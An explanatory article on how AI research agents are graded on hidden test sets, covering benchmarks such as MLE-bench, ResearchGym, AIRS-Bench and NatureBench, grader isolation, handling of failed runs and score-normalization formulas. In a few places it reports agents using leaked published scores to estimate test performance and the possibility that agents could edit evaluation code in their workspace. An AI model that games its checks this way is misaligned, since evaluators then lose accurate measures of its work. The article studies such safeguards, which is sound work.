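# Automated Grading of AI Research Agents on Hidden Test Sets and Against Baselines

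## What hidden-test grading of research agents is

Hidden-test grading measures how well an AI agent does machine-learning research. The agent works alone on a problem for hours or days. A separate program then scores its result on data whose correct answers the agent never had, and the people running the test compare that score with those of a simple method, a published result, or human competitors on the same problem. Machine-learning researchers developed most of this process decades ago to judge one another's work, and since about 2024 they have applied it to language models that run experiments by themselves.

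### One task from start to score

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark from September 2026, contains 29 tasks of this kind. In one, "Selecting Bird Images Across Hidden Background Groups", the agent gets a description of the task, a workspace where it can write and run programs, and 24 hours without internet access. It can submit solutions as often as it likes, and after each submission it sees a score and the time remaining. The scoring program runs in its own container, isolated from the agent's workspace. It also scores the agent's best submissions on a further set of data. The agent never sees these scores, and the benchmark's ranking depends only on them.

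A *research agent* is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments on its own to improve a result. It can submit a list of predictions, and *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) also counts trained model weights, faster code or the answer to a question as submissions.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a *harness* (many papers say "scaffold"), the program that gives it tools, a time budget and a way to submit. In the bird task, the harness passes the model the task, the history of its earlier experiments and the time left, runs the commands the model writes, and summarizes the conversation before each new experiment. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are harnesses that programmers use every day. A score depends on both the model and the harness. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tried three harnesses,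 and runs in two of them tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, although the instructions called for the full 24 hours. The third kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out.

The *metric* is the formula that turns a solution into a number. In the bird task it is worst-group accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in the group of pictures where the model does worst. A model that does well on most backgrounds but badly on one therefore gets a low score. Other tasks use speed or the average squared error of a forecast.

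The data for such a task have three parts. The agent's model learns from the *training set*, which contains examples and their labels, the correct answers. The agent uses the *validation set* to compare candidate solutions as it works. If one training recipe gets more validation pictures right than another, the agent keeps it. In the bird task, the score returned after each submission is a validation score. The agent does not use the *hidden test set* to develop its solution. Only the *grader*, a program the agent cannot access, has the test labels, and it uses them to compute the official score.

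A worst-group accuracy of 80% could beat every known result or fall short of what a simple method achieves, so benchmark designers fix two points of comparison. The *baseline* is the result of a simple or existing method, which the agent should beat. The *reference solution* is a strong known result, from a publication or from experts.

Bespoke Labs sets a baseline and an upper reference score for each task. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took theirs from the literature. They started with the code of five papers that had won distinctions at 2025 conferences, removed each paper's own method, and left the data, evaluation scripts and older methods in place. The agent starts from the remaining code, and the older methods' scores are its baselines. The removed method's score is the reference, a "soft" upper bound because an agent can exceed it. To check the setup,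 they put the removed method back and recovered the published scores with small deviations. Some benchmarks have no upper reference score. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), the score is the percentage improvement over the baseline.

Training a model involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, and a language model's output is partly random too. A *seed* is the number used to generate a run's random choices. Benchmark papers use the word more loosely. In MLE-bench and ResearchGym, "three seeds" means three complete runs of the agent on each task, which may produce quite different results.

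### Why the labels stay hidden

A program can get a perfect score on examples it has already seen without learning anything, by storing every picture with its label and looking up the answer. It would be useless on a new picture. Ordinary models do a milder version of this. If most of the training pictures of one species happen to come from one photographer, a model may rely on the photographer's style to identify the species and do worse on anyone else's pictures. New examples expose the problem because they don't share that coincidence.

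Test examples need to be kept out of model selection as well as training. Suppose a model would be right on a share *p* of all pictures of the relevant kind, and the test set holds *n* of them. The model's test score equals *p* on average, with a typical error of √(p(1−p)/n), only if nobody used the test pictures to train or choose the model.

*Dataset splitting*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, gives an example of what can happen when someone keeps adjusting a method and rechecking it on the same test items. On 100 test items, a student's method gets 64% right and a rival's gets 68%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, then keeps trying and reaches 77% after eight experiments. By the standard error formula, a method with a true accuracy of 64% will typically score about five points too high or too low on 100 items. If eight variants all had that true accuracy and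 their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 71% on average. Some of the 77% is therefore probably luck, and the student can no longer use those 100 items to measure how much.

Research agents do this kind of selection repeatedly. AIRA-dojo, the agent that Foster and colleagues worked with, grows a tree of candidate programs. At each step it modifies the program with the highest validation score, and at the end it submits the highest scorer in the whole tree. Because the agent selects programs by their validation scores throughout the search, only data outside that loop can fairly measure how well the submitted program performs.

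Benchmarks with "hidden" tests differ a good deal in how much they keep from the agent. In MLE-bench, the agent can check that its file has a valid format but gets no score back. In AIRS-Bench, the set of 20 tasks that Foster and colleagues used, the agent receives the test inputs without labels and has to estimate its progress from data it sets aside itself. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) kept the labels secret but told the agent the score of each solution, up to ten times, and reported the best score. In ResearchGym, agents can run the grading script themselves.

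*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) lets the agent check a quick proxy metric as often as it likes for four hours, then discards everything except the source code, reruns the code from scratch and scores the result. On some tasks, the proxy metric uses the same data as the final evaluation, which takes too much compute to run in full during the four hours. Hiding the labels is a separate protection from hiding the scores, and a benchmark may have only one of them.

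### From competitions to agent benchmarks

Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. One reason for their rise was that many funders in the mid-1980s were wary of AI, whose results had fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, who managed a speech-recognition programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech data, and judged the programme by performance on them. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes the linguist Kenneth Ward Church, who called the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church also recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour.

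Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* credits much of the success of predictive modelling to this pattern, called the Common Task Framework. It requires a public training set, competitors working on the same prediction problem, and a referee who runs their entries on test data they cannot access.

The Netflix Prize made the format famous. From October 2006 to September 2009, 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 attempts to predict how subscribers would rate films, for a grand prize of $1 million. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half to score entries for a running leaderboard and the rest to decide the winner.

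Kaggle, founded in 2010, made this routine and has hosted hundreds of competitions. Contestants download the test inputs without the labels and submit their predictions (Blum and Hardt, *The Ladder*, 2015). Kaggle uses one part of the labels for a *public leaderboard*, visible during the contest, and the rest for a *private leaderboard*, revealed at the end. It splits the labels because every published score reveals a little about the labels used to compute it. A contestant who submits often enough could climb the public leaderboard without a better model, though Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of serious overfitting in practice (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019).

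Finished competitions were convenient for testing AI agents because each came with data, a metric and a record of how well people had done. On 10 October 2024 OpenAI released MLE-bench, for which Chan and colleagues turned 75 Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents and used the private leaderboards as the human baseline. Each agent was a language model in a harness and had at most 24 hours per competition.

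Later benchmarks moved from competitions to published research. AIRS-Bench takes its tasks from papers with state-of-the-art results, and DeltaML-Bench builds its 48 tasks on the code that accompanies papers. One reason to choose recent papers, according to Garikaparthi and colleagues, is that solutions to older tasks are probably in the models' training data. A paper also leaves more room for invention than a contest with a known winning approach. But papers rarely come with hundreds of human entries, so an agent's result can usually be compared with only a few published numbers.

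### Four verdicts on the same work

The hidden-test score is one of several possible ways to judge an agent's work when the 24 hours of the bird task are over. A fixed formula determines the score, regardless of how persuasive the agent's write-up is or how the agent got its result. An agent that reached the top by averaging twenty standard networks would get the same credit as one that got there with a new idea. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of performance metrics in general, so their study compares the design of the agents' methods with that of human ones.

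The agent's *self-reported score* may be a validation score from its log or a claim in its final report. It is the easiest score to obtain, and in ordinary use, where nobody has set aside a hidden test, it may be the only one. Garikaparthi and colleagues object that systems which claim to automate research from end to end have often relied on self-reported studies, without any standard comparison between systems, and that this makes them seem more capable than they are.

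A *language-model judge* is a model that rates the work, often against a written rubric. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, has GPT-6 Astra grade each submission item by item, averages four gradings, and reports the share of rubric items that earned the highest rating. Such a judge can rate things that have no metric, such as whether an experiment bears on the question, but it can also make mistakes. The Max Planck Institute's essay warns that these judges are biased in their own favour, and Garikaparthi and colleagues add that superficial novelty can raise their ratings.

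Human experts are the slowest and most expensive source. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a design they call a shadow evaluation. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer them, and had the same researchers review the resulting papers. Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found or memorized the answers. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions. In an essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, that they may have preferred their own approach, and that two papers make a small sample.

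These verdicts can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the grader measures whether a score improved on new data, while an expert reviewer mostly judges whether the work taught anyone anything. Readers go wrong when they mistake one verdict for another, for instance by treating an agent's validation score as its hidden-test score.

### Why laboratories and forecasters want the scores

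Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie precautions to what their models can do, and one ability they watch for is doing AI research. The worry is that a model that can do AI researchers' work could speed up the development of its successors until people cannot check them fast enough. OpenAI lists AI self-improvement beside biological, chemical and cyber capabilities in connection with its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. Chan and colleagues offered MLE-bench as a measure for that framework and its counterparts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

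A test helps with such decisions only while models still fail part of it. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic had reached this limit by its February 2026 risk report. Its models had saturated most of its autonomy evaluations, so it based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A survey avoids the test's ceiling but relies on the judgment of a few insiders.

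Forecasters want to know how close AI is to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI agents automate AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their essay that benchmarks have been the main evidence on this. The disagreement is over how much of research can be graded. After an experiment with automated alignment researchers, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that automated research is already practical on "outcome-gradable" problems, those whose results can be scored. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues accept that progress on such problems has been fast, especially in making AI systems more efficient, but they doubt that it will carry over to research where success is hard to verify. They disclose that they are known for a particular position in this debate.

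Their argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *g* of the work speeds up by a factor of *s* and the rest does not, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1−g)+g/s). If agents do the gradable part of AI research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about twice as fast when that part is half of the work, and about nine times as fast when it is nine tenths. The forecast depends heavily on both *g* and *s*, but hidden-test scores are evidence about *s* and contain almost no information about *g*.

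## How a submission is scored, step by step

A research agent's official score comes from a process with several steps. The agent makes a submission, a program checks its format, and the grader either runs it or compares it with the hidden labels. If there is nothing to score, the benchmark's rules determine the score. Designers make different choices at every step, so the same agent can look better on one benchmark than on another even though its ability hasn't changed.

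### What the agent hands in

The simplest submission is a file of predictions. MLE-bench accepts only a CSV file, a plain-text table with a row for each test example, and *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format. The grader matches the rows with the labels and applies the metric, which usually takes little computing. But the file doesn't show how the agent arrived at its answers. In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues require the predictions to come from a trained model and forbid the agent to fill them in from its own knowledge. To enforce this, they have to search the agent's logs and code.

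Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, ran into the same limit with medical data. In three of their tasks, a model raises alarms about patients hour by hour, and its output for each hour may use only data available by then. The agents submit prediction files, which don't show whether the model used later data. So for two of their four agents, Zhou and colleagues reran the submissions' code with the end of each patient's record removed and checked whether the alarms for the remaining hours changed. A change meant that the model had used later data.

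When the submission is a program, the grader can control its input on every run. The evaluator in *GRACE-DS* (2026), a data-science benchmark, runs the agent's program on validation rows while the agent is working and once on the hidden test rows at the end. AI4AI-Bench reruns the source code from scratch and also checks that the training works a second time. A grader that runs the code may still not score it independently. The scoring script in *DeltaML-Bench* calls an evaluation function that belongs to the agent's solution, so the official score depends partly on the agent's code.

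An agent can also submit trained weights. In PostTrainBench, which Lupidi and colleagues compare with their own benchmark, agents train four base language models further to raise their scores on five benchmarks. The grader can run the submitted model on any input, including examples written after the agent finished, but it is hard to work out from the weights what data the agent trained on. *DataSense-Bench* (2026) has the agent submit the data instead. The agent sorts training examples into groups and predicts how useful each group will be, and the benchmark then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each group. Every agent's data go through the same training procedure, but each submission requires several training runs.

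In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues grade the agent's whole workspace with the original papers' evaluation scripts. They grade each of the 39 sub-tasks separately, which lets them measure how much of a project an agent finishes as well as how good the result is. Their GPT-5 agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. An agent could edit the evaluation code in its workspace, which is one reason they audit every run after it ends. *FML-bench* (2026) also takes a whole codebase, but its own framework runs the validation and the final test.

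### Where the hidden test set comes from

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They excluded Community Competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. To qualify, a competition needed a clear description, a metric they could compute locally, and training and test data from the same distribution. At least two machine-learning engineers reviewed each of the 75 competitions they kept. They set aside another seven for developing agents.

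Kaggle often keeps the test labels private even after a competition ends, so for most competitions Chan and colleagues split the public training data into new training and test sets. They usually held out a tenth as the hidden test set and gave the agent the rest for training.

For some competitions, a random tenth of the training data would have made a poor test set, so MLE-bench split the data differently. In a competition about lung disease, it held out a tenth of the patients so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. In one about fashion purchases, the original test covered the week after the training data, so MLE-bench held out the last week of the training data. A tenth of the New York taxi data would have been 5.5 million rides, but Kaggle's own test set had only 9,914, so MLE-bench held out that number. A few competitions, such as one on detecting insults, needed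 no new split because the organizers had released the test labels.

As a result, agents are scored on different data from the people on the leaderboard. Agents usually also have less training data. In a competition on kidney images, Kaggle supplied eight training samples and tested on about ten others. MLE-bench uses three of the eight as its test set, which leaves an agent five for training.

Chan and colleagues checked whether each competition's example submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and whether gold-medal submissions got results consistent with the human leaderboard. If the example contains only placeholder values, the first check shows little about how hard the new test set is for a good model. The second check is more informative. Chan and colleagues expect scores to be comparable "especially on average", which is a sensible limit because chance differences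 between the test sets partly cancel over 75 competitions but could easily decide a comparison on three kidney samples. Averaging also does not remove differences that always shift scores in the same direction, such as agents' smaller training sets or newer tools.

The scripts that prepare the data can also contain errors. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) repairs four MLE-bench tasks. In one, the agent's files lacked the structures of some test molecules, which it needed to make predictions. In the other three, the files leaked information about the answers. The repairs change only what the agent receives, not the splits or hidden answers.

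AIRS-Bench avoids the mismatch with the human results by scoring the agent on the same examples as the paper with the best known result. Lupidi and colleagues use each published dataset's own test split, remove the labels from the agent's copy, and confirm that the paper used the same split and metric. But the full datasets, including the labels, are on the public site Hugging Face, and agents might find them there because they have internet access for using pretrained models. MLE-bench is not much better protected, because most of its hidden labels were once public training labels.

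One way to test a finished task is to give an agent the original paper and see whether it can reproduce the published score. *NatureBench* (2026), whose tasks come from papers in Nature-family journals, did this with two models, then dropped 45 tasks for systematic defects and repaired 17. Of the final 90 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the published result on 30 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 21. Both succeeded on 16, typically scoring within a few percent of the paper's result, which is good evidence that those tasks are sound. Neither model reproduced the result on 55 tasks, which *NatureBench* attributes to the agents' limits and the fixed budget.

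### Keeping the grader out of reach

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks with three operations. "Setup" gives the agent labelled training data, test inputs and a sample of the required format, "submit" saves its predictions, and "grade" scores them. The agent works in a container, a closed-off software environment, while the test labels and the grading stay outside.

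In AutoResearchExam, Bespoke Labs takes a snapshot of each submission and grades it in a fresh container, so leftovers from an earlier attempt cannot affect the result. *NatureBench* runs its grader as a service on the host machine, and the agent can only send it requests. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) also puts the workspace and the grader in separate containers and blocks the agent's network access.

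Scores can leak to an agent even when the test labels stay hidden. In *TasteVal* (2026), a Researcher agent specifies experiments, and a Coder agent runs them and computes both validation and test scores. A server strips the test scores from everything it sends the Researcher, and a monitor rejects reports that mention them. Ellington and colleagues kept the results file outside the container, but the task documentation inside the container gave the published score for most tasks. In two long attempts, the agent used such scores to estimate how well it was doing on the test.

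Separation also protects the agent from a broken grader. *AOS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on streams of tasks and ran about twenty graders inside the container the agent had used. That container lacked pytest, a common program for running software tests, so the graders failed before checking the agent's work, which then scored zero. The standard check, which runs the grader on a reference solution, had missed the fault because some reference solutions install pytest themselves. *AOS-Bench* calls such results "false zeros" and excludes the affected tasks.

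### What the agent learns about its score

Agents in MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench get no score until the end, so they have to judge their progress on training data they set aside. In AIRS-Bench, the agent can also read the evaluation script and use it to compute the official metric on that data. The Kaggle contestants on MLE-bench's leaderboards got more feedback, according to Chan and colleagues, because competitions often allow up to five scored submissions a day.

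In AutoResearchExam, the agent works from validation scores. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, Bespoke Labs also runs the hidden test, so it can track the hidden score over the full 24 hours. *FML-bench* and *VibeTraining-Bench* run the hidden test only once, after the agent finishes. They differ in how much the agent sees before then. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, where the agent improves another AI agent, each validation request returns a score and a record of what the candidate did on every validation task. This record makes faults much easier to find than a score alone would, but it also gives the agent more detail about particular validation examples, which it could overfit.

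ResearchGym and *NatureBench* give the agent its official score on request. The grader in *NatureBench* returns the raw scores on every metric, the distance from the published result and the best score so far. The agent can then use the test set as a validation set, so the final score no longer comes from data held out from its search. The arrangement still has some merit, because the agent knows exactly what it has to beat, and researchers who develop a method on a public benchmark can usually rerun its test script too.

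### Time and computing power

Agents earn every score within set limits on time and hardware. Chan and colleagues gave each agent a machine with one A10 GPU, a chip for training models. With 100 hours instead of the usual 24, GPT-4o won medals in 11.8% of competitions rather than 8.7%. A second GPU made little difference, and in the logs they read, the agent never tried to use it. Human contestants often had weeks or months.

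Budgets vary widely between benchmarks. AIRS-Bench also allows 24 hours, but on an H200, a far more powerful chip. *NatureBench* allows four hours and attributes about a quarter of the agents' failures to insufficient compute. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their own agent 12 hours and $10 worth of model use, but gave Claude Code and Codex 24 hours and $20, so differences in their scores could come from the harness or the budget. The budget's effect may be small, because another 12 hours and $10 did not improve their own agent's best runs.

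Benchmarks also differ in whether scoring uses part of the agent's budget. *NatureBench* stops the clock while it scores a submission, whereas *TasteVal* counts scoring against the computing budget.

### When there is nothing to score

Agents often fail to produce a usable submission. The best agent that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 submitted something on 98.4% of its runs, but a valid file on only 82.8%. Agents did not always use the format checker, although the instructions encouraged them to. In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues found that 59.3% of submissions were valid. The newer models in *NatureBench* did better, and each of the twelve received a score on at least 93% of tasks.

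Some benchmarks try to keep agents from ending without a valid submission. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) has the agent produce a valid submission early and keep it valid, so an agent that runs out of time loses only the chance to improve it further. In *DataSense-Bench*, an agent whose first submission is invalid may try once more within the same four hours.

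Failures that aren't the agent's fault should not count against it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, reports 768 scored runs for its eight main agents. Another 341 runs ended because the connection to the model or the testing infrastructure failed. These were not scored, and were either continued or replaced with new runs. Running out of time or memory does count against the agent. A run's score never determines whether it enters the results, since testers could otherwise raise an agent's average by repeating its bad runs.

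If failed runs count, the benchmark has to assign them a score. If a share *v* of runs is valid, with an average score of *m*, and each failed run gets the value *f*, the overall average is *vm* + (1−*v*)*f*. Leaving the failures out gives *m*. AIRS-Bench sets *f* to zero, which on its scale is also the worst valid score any agent got on the task. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) replaces each missing prediction with an uninformative answer, such as a random label or a confidence of 0.5, so an agent that delivers nothing scores the same as one that guesses.

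The choice can change an average a good deal:

| Result | Failures left out | Failures counted | Value of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mean in Ellington and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.6% | 0 |
| AI Scientist v2, mean in Zhou and colleagues | 0.467 | 0.355 | 0 |
| Claude Code, mean in Garikaparthi and colleagues | 0.601 | 0.240 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, mean in *NatureBench* | −3.14 | −2.81 | −1 |

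Leaving failures out of an average can mean comparing agents on different tasks, and an agent gains if it fails on the hard ones. In ResearchGym, Claude Code had a valid result on the main part of only two of the five tasks, while Codex had one on all five. With failures left out, Claude Code's average of 0.601 is close to Codex's 0.621, but on the two tasks where both succeeded, Codex averaged 0.738. Medians are less sensitive to whether failures are counted. In the study by Ellington and colleagues, 23 of 180 attempts produced nothing to score, and the median was 95.5% with or without them.

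Zero on the scale of *NatureBench* means matching the published result, so a failed task gets −1. Valid scores can be much lower. If the metric is an error and the agent's error is four times the published one, its score is −3. A few very low scores pulled GPT-5.5's average over its 76 valid tasks down to −3.14, so including its 14 failed tasks at −1 raised the average. It also lowered the median from +0.001 to −0.055. *NatureBench* relies mainly on the share of tasks where an agent matches or clearly beats the paper, and a failure counts as a miss there.

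## Converting a raw metric into a score relative to a baseline

On the bird task in AutoResearchExam, Claude Opus 5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.67%. On another of the benchmark's tasks, about generating video faster, it reached an image quality of 41.28 decibels. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because their units differ, so Bespoke Labs and other benchmark designers convert each raw metric into a normalized score. This score compares the agent's result with fixed points called anchors, usually the baseline, the reference solution and the best possible value.

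An agent's score depends heavily on which formula the designers choose. Suppose an agent reaches an accuracy of 0.88 on an image classification task where the baseline has 0.80, the published reference has 0.90, and a perfect classifier would have 1.00. Seven formulas in current use give this result scores ranging from −0.02 to 0.98. Below, *s* is the agent's result, *b* the baseline, *r* the reference and *o* the best possible value.

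### Comparing with the published result alone

ResearchGym (Garikaparthi et al.) divides the agent's result, *s*, by the published result, *r*. For example, an agent that gets 0.88 against a published 0.90 scores about 0.98. A score of 1 means the agent matched the paper.

The baseline does not appear in this formula, so a score can be high even when the agent has added nothing. In the example, an agent that ran the baseline unchanged would score 0.89. The baselines in ResearchGym itself score between 0.83 and 0.99. One of its tasks is continual learning, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting earlier ones. The best of three GPT-5 runs on this task averaged 86.02% accuracy over the course of learning, compared with 92.54% for the published method. That run scores 0.93, even though it did worse than the strongest baseline, which reached 91.72% and was in the agent's starting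 files. Garikaparthi and colleagues point out that many of their scores above 0.9 are below the baseline. They also count how often a run beats the baseline, which happened in 1 of 15 runs.

*NatureBench* uses the relative gap to the published result, *g* = (*s* − *r*)/|*r*|, and reverses the sign for metrics such as error, where lower is better. The example scores −0.02. For a positive metric where higher is better, *g* is the ratio *s*/*r* minus one.

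The size of *g* depends on whether the metric counts successes or mistakes. The agent in the example has an error rate of 0.12 against the reference's 0.10, so its *g* is −0.20 for error rate, nine times as large as the −0.022 for accuracy. The gap grows as the published result approaches perfection. An accuracy of 0.95 against a published 0.99 gives −0.04, while the corresponding error rates, 0.05 and 0.01, give −4. *NatureBench* reports an audit of every task with extreme scores, which found no faulty tasks and traced the scores to dividing by the reference result. Claude Opus 4.7 had a median *g* of −0.007 but a mean of −4.54.

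This problem also affects one of the two shares that the benchmark mainly relies on. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the published result (*g* of at least 0) on 47.8% of tasks and clearly surpassed it (*g* above 0.1) on 17.8%. The first share is unaffected because dividing by |*r*| never changes the sign of *g*, but the second depends on how the metric is expressed. If the published accuracy is 0.90, an agent needs more than 0.99 to clearly surpass it, and if the published accuracy is 0.91 or higher, even a perfect result falls short. If the same 0.90 accuracy is reported as an error rate of 0.10, anything below 0.09 is enough. Some of the drop from 47.8% to 17.8% may therefore come from metrics with no room for a 10% gain.

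### Measuring the gain over the baseline

*Gap closed* is the agent's gain over the baseline divided by the reference's gain over the baseline, (*s* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*). In the example, the agent gained 0.08 and the reference 0.10, so the score is 0.80. Some papers call this score "performance gap recovered", and Anthropic used it in its experiment with automated alignment researchers.

Gap closed has the same value whether the metric is accuracy or error, and whether or not we change the unit or add a constant to every result. The ratio used in ResearchGym is the special case where the baseline is zero, which is why it gives such high scores on tasks where any reasonable method already comes close to the reference result.

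Gap closed is unstable when the baseline and the published method score almost the same, because it divides by the difference between them. In the continual-learning task, they are only 0.82 percentage points apart, and the agent's best run was 5.70 points below the baseline. Its ratio of 0.93 becomes a gap closed of about −7. A small gap also inflates successes. On one metric of a ResearchGym task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, the baseline scored 0.448, the published method 0.463 and the best GPT-5 run 0.589, which is a gap closed of 9.4. The published standard deviations for the baseline and the published method, 0.013 and 0.007, are comparable to the 0.015 gap between their scores. If those two scores had been slightly different, the same run's gap closed could have been half as large or several times larger.

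*FML-bench* avoids small denominators by dividing the gain by the metric's full range, from its theoretical worst value to its best. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so the example scores 0.08. This method needs no published reference, and one point of accuracy counts the same on every task. But the highest possible score depends on the baseline. It is 0.20 for an agent that starts from 0.80 and 0.02 for one that starts from 0.98.

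Scores on this scale are also hard to compare across tasks because three of the benchmark's 18 tasks use metrics with no natural worst value, so the baseline takes its place in the denominator. On one of these, which involves making a language model forget part of its training data, the six agents' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. On an image recognition task with an ordinary range, they ranged from 0.005 to 0.014. *FML-bench* warns that the overall mean combines scores on different scales. The forgetting task alone supplies about 27% of the total for the top agent, The AI Scientist v2, and about 41% for its predecessor. Without that task, The AI Scientist v2 would fall just behind the runner-up, Autoresearch, averaging 0.149 against Autoresearch's 0.151. The two are too close for either order to mean much, but their ranking should not depend on one task's denominator.

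The formula also replaces negative values with zero, so an agent that makes the method worse gets the same score as one that leaves it alone. This is defensible because a researcher whose changes fail can always go back to the baseline. But clamping each run before averaging means that random variation can raise the score of an agent whose changes have no real effect. If its three runs come out at +0.02, 0 and −0.02, the average is zero without clamping and about 0.007 with it.

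### Giving more credit near the optimum

The formulas so far treat a gain from 0.80 to 0.81 like a gain from 0.98 to 0.99 on the same task, although the second removes half of the remaining errors and is usually much harder to get. In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues therefore score the logarithm of the distance to the best possible value. If *d* is the agent's distance from *o*, *d*₀ the distance of the lower anchor and *d*ᵣ that of the reference, the score is

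log(*d*₀/*d*) / log(*d*₀/*d*ᵣ).

With 0.80 as the lower anchor, the distances from a perfect score of 1 are 0.12 for the agent, 0.20 for the lower anchor and 0.10 for the reference. The agent's distance is smaller than the lower anchor's by a factor of 1.67, and the reference's is smaller by a factor of 2, so the score is log 1.67/log 2, or about 0.74. Reducing the distance by the same factor always earns the same credit, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth as much as going from 0.90 to 0.99. Lupidi and colleagues call this the "march of 9s" transform, after AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for the effort of making a system more reliable.

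They also computed a linear version, which is gap closed measured from the same lower anchor. The average score across all agents was lower on the log scale for 18 of the 20 tasks. A web traffic forecasting task averaged 0.45 on the linear scale and 0.08 on the log scale, which moved it from the ninth easiest task to the seventeenth. A molecular property prediction task went from 0.74 to 0.35, which moved it from first to seventh.

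A likely cause is that both tasks use error metrics, which have no upper limit, and that AIRS-Bench uses the worst run of any agent as its lower anchor. Suppose the worst run has an error of 100, the published reference has an error of 1, and an agent has an error of 10. On the linear scale the agent scores 0.91, because the worst run is so far from the reference that an error of 10 looks close to it. On the log scale the agent scores 0.50, which better describes an error ten times that of the reference.

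The log scale would give a perfect result an infinite score. It also gives the most credit for eliminating the last few errors, and on many datasets some of those may be caused by wrong labels.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, keep every score below or at 1. Their benchmark asks agents to invent machine-learning methods, and each of its 140 tasks comes with at least three strong human methods. The worst of these scores 0, the best scores 0.5, and the theoretical limit scores 1. If the metric has a limit, the formula is

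((*s* − *b*)/(*o* − *b*))^γ,

where *b* is the worst human method and the exponent γ is whatever puts the best one at exactly 0.5. If the two human methods in the example have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90, the better one is already halfway to perfection, so γ is 1 and the agent scores 0.08/0.20, or 0.40. If the better method had reached 0.96, γ would be about 3.1, and an agent at 0.90 would score only 0.12. For metrics without a limit, the score is (3^*x* − 1)/(3^*x* + 1), where *x* is gap closed. Matching the best human method again gives 0.5, closing the gap twice over gives 0.8, and no result reaches 1.

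Each task has several settings, such as different datasets. Lyu and colleagues combine the settings' scores with a geometric mean, so a zero in one setting makes the task score zero. The best human methods average 42.6 out of 100 in their results, below the 50 one might expect, because different methods can be best in different settings. For example, if one method scores 0.5 and 0.3 in two settings and another scores 0.3 and 0.5, the best score in each setting is 0.5, but both methods get √(0.5 × 0.3), or 0.39, for the task. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 36.0 should therefore be compared with 42.6.

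Bespoke Labs also puts the reference near the middle of the scale. It first computes *u*, the agent's progress in units of the reference's progress, and then converts it to *u*/(1 + *u*). The result is 0 at the baseline, 0.5 at the reference (*u* = 1), 0.75 at *u* = 3, and never more than 1. There are three versions of *u*:

- For metrics with a known best value, *u* is the log score above, with the baseline as the lower anchor. The example gives 0.74/1.74, or 0.42.
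- For metrics that can take any value, such as the total reward in a game, *u* is gap closed. If accuracy belonged here, the example would give 0.80/1.80, or 0.44.
- For positive metrics that may span many orders of magnitude, such as speed, *u* is log₂(1 + gap closed), so very large gains count for less.

A result below the baseline counts as *u* = 0. On some tasks, scores from 0 to 0.1 are for methods weaker than the usual baseline, and the reference then earns 0.55.

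On 22 tasks that need no GPU, Claude Opus 5 finished its full runs with an average hidden-test score of 0.592, somewhat above the typical reference score. The leaderboard instead uses the score averaged over the whole 24 hours, so an agent that stays at zero for 12 hours and then matches the reference until the end gets 0.25.

### What 0.5 means

The table applies each formula to the example task. The last column gives the accuracy an agent would need for a score of 0.5.

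| Scale | Baseline (0.80) | Agent (0.88) | Reference (0.90) | Perfect (1.00) | Accuracy that scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to published result | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Relative gap | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | impossible |
| Share of full range | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 | impossible |
| Gap closed | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| Log scale | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.86 |
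| MLS-Bench scale | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Saturating map | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

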